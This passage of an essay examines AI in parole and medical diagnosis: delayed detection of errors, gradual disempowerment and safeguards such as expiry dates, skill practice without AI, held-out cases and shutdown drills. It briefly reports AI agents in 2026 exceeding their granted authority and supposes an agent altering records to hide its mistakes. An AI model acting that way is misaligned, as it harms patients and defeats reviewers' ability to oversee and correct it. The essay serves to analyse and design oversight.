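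Errors in an AI's parole ratings can take years to discover. If a state measures arrests over three years, it can't fully check this year's ratings until three years after the last prisoner rated this year is released. A board that decides 4,000 cases a year would decide another 12,000 during those three years. Cancer screening has a similar delay, because a missed tumour may take years to cause symptoms.

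Developers can respond by retraining the model on recent cases, but this can overwrite some of what the model learned before, so they need to test each version on the old cases too. Retraining can also reinforce a mistake. For example, heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to extra arrests there, which can make the model's earlier predictions look correct in the new training data.

The product itself can change after approval, as Germany's screening program and Epic's sepsis model did. An update may well improve the product, but a hospital that tested the old version no longer knows the error rate of the one it is using. Continuous monitoring, which Britain's commission recommends, helps only if someone can still recognise an error.

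### Many small delegations

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these local losses could add up until people lose influence over society, without any sudden takeover by AI. As machines replace human workers, culture and government would also come to depend less on people, and institutions would slowly stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" and could end in an existential catastrophe.

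Parole and diagnosis show, on a small scale, how people might gradually lose control of decisions to AI. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic program trains fewer radiologists, so fewer people can check the program or do the work without it. Later managers then have a stronger reason to rely on the program than the managers who bought it had. Each manager could make a sensible choice and still leave the hospital with fewer options.

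In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people notice a change, argue about it and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects AI's future to include reversals and serious social conflict, some of it caused merely by the expectation of powerful AI.

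Several cases support him. Flint's residents got rid of an algorithm for finding dangerous pipes, Utah's medical board demanded a halt to automated renewals, and Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits after the state introduced a risk score. Resistance isn't always wise, though, since Flint found fewer bad pipes afterwards. Doctors have professional bodies and patients can sue, but prisoners have much less power to resist. Jeffrey Ewert waited 18 years for Canada's Supreme Court to declare that the prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check the tools it used on him.

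The thesis of Kulveit and colleagues is therefore more plausible for parole than for medicine, but we can't tell from either field whether a whole society would lose control. Someone who doubts that it would could still worry that a particular hospital or parole board will find its decision hard to take back.

### Scores and agents

All this can happen even with a points worksheet, which only produces a number. The worksheet changes only when someone changes it, and anyone with the rules can recalculate a result by hand, so any loss of control comes entirely from what people have done with it.

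An LLM agent, by contrast, is a language model that can use tools, for example to search a patient's records, order a test or send a prescription, and that chooses its next step as it goes along. It may therefore take an action that nobody authorised. In 2026 some AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them, although these incidents did not involve parole or diagnosis. They don't show that a medical agent would do the same, but they are a good reason to set technical limits on what it can do instead of relying on instructions.

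An agent that prepares prescription renewals could have permission to read a patient's record but not to alter it. If it could alter the record, it might change the evidence a reviewer would later need to find its mistakes. A separate system should log the agent's actions for the same reason.

### Keeping the decision recoverable

Expiry dates are the easiest safeguard to adopt. If permission to use an AI system lapses after two years, its supporters have to make their case again, whereas under a permanent rule its critics would have to make the case for ending it. Utah's temporary agreement with Doctronic works roughly like this. However, permission for a useful tool may lapse because legislators are busy or divided. Renewal can also become a formality, particularly if the people who would do the work instead have already left. An expiry date should therefore come with a list of results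 that officials must publish before the renewal vote.

Hospitals can try to preserve skills by having doctors periodically work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulations, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. They do not think losing practice is always harmful, because doctors may spend the attention they save on other parts of the examination. In their view, the loss becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, also recommends practice without AI.

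In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after the program was introduced, but their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. Practising on real patients without AI could also harm them if the AI helps. By the study's figures, 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about 29 fewer people than 1,000 with it. Simulations would avoid that harm, but hospitals would have to check that skills learned in a simulator carry over to patients.

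Held-out cases are those that people decide without the machine, so that there is always something to compare it with. A state with a bar like Louisiana's could give a random selection of the excluded prisoners an ordinary hearing. The board could still refuse them, which would limit the risk to the public but not remove it. Dane County's trial shows that a court can randomise who sees a score without disrupting its work. The main problem is getting enough cases. If the board released 100 of these prisoners and 30 were arrested, the true arrest rate for such releases could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. A small state would need years to get a firm estimate.

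Random checks are even less efficient for rare diseases. Suppose again that a program reads 100,000 X-rays a year and misses ten cancers. If radiologists reread a random 2% of the X-rays it cleared, they would find one of those misses about once every five years. It makes more sense to follow everyone the program clears, as MASAI did when it counted interval cancers, and to use the rereading mainly to keep radiologists in practice.

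The last safeguard is a shutdown plan that staff have tried. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a screening programme cut its radiologists by the same proportion and the AI then had to stop, each remaining radiologist would have almost 80% more work. They might manage for a day, or postpone some screening for a month, but new radiologists take years to train. The programme could use an annual drill to find out how long it could cope, but some patients would face delays and the programme would have to pay more radiologists than it normally needs.

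A parole board could stop using a score immediately, since its members can still read files and question prisoners. But if Louisiana lifted its bar on parole for the roughly 13,000 people with moderate or high ratings, it could receive thousands of applications at once. The state would need a plan for who gets the first hearings and where to find enough people to hold them.
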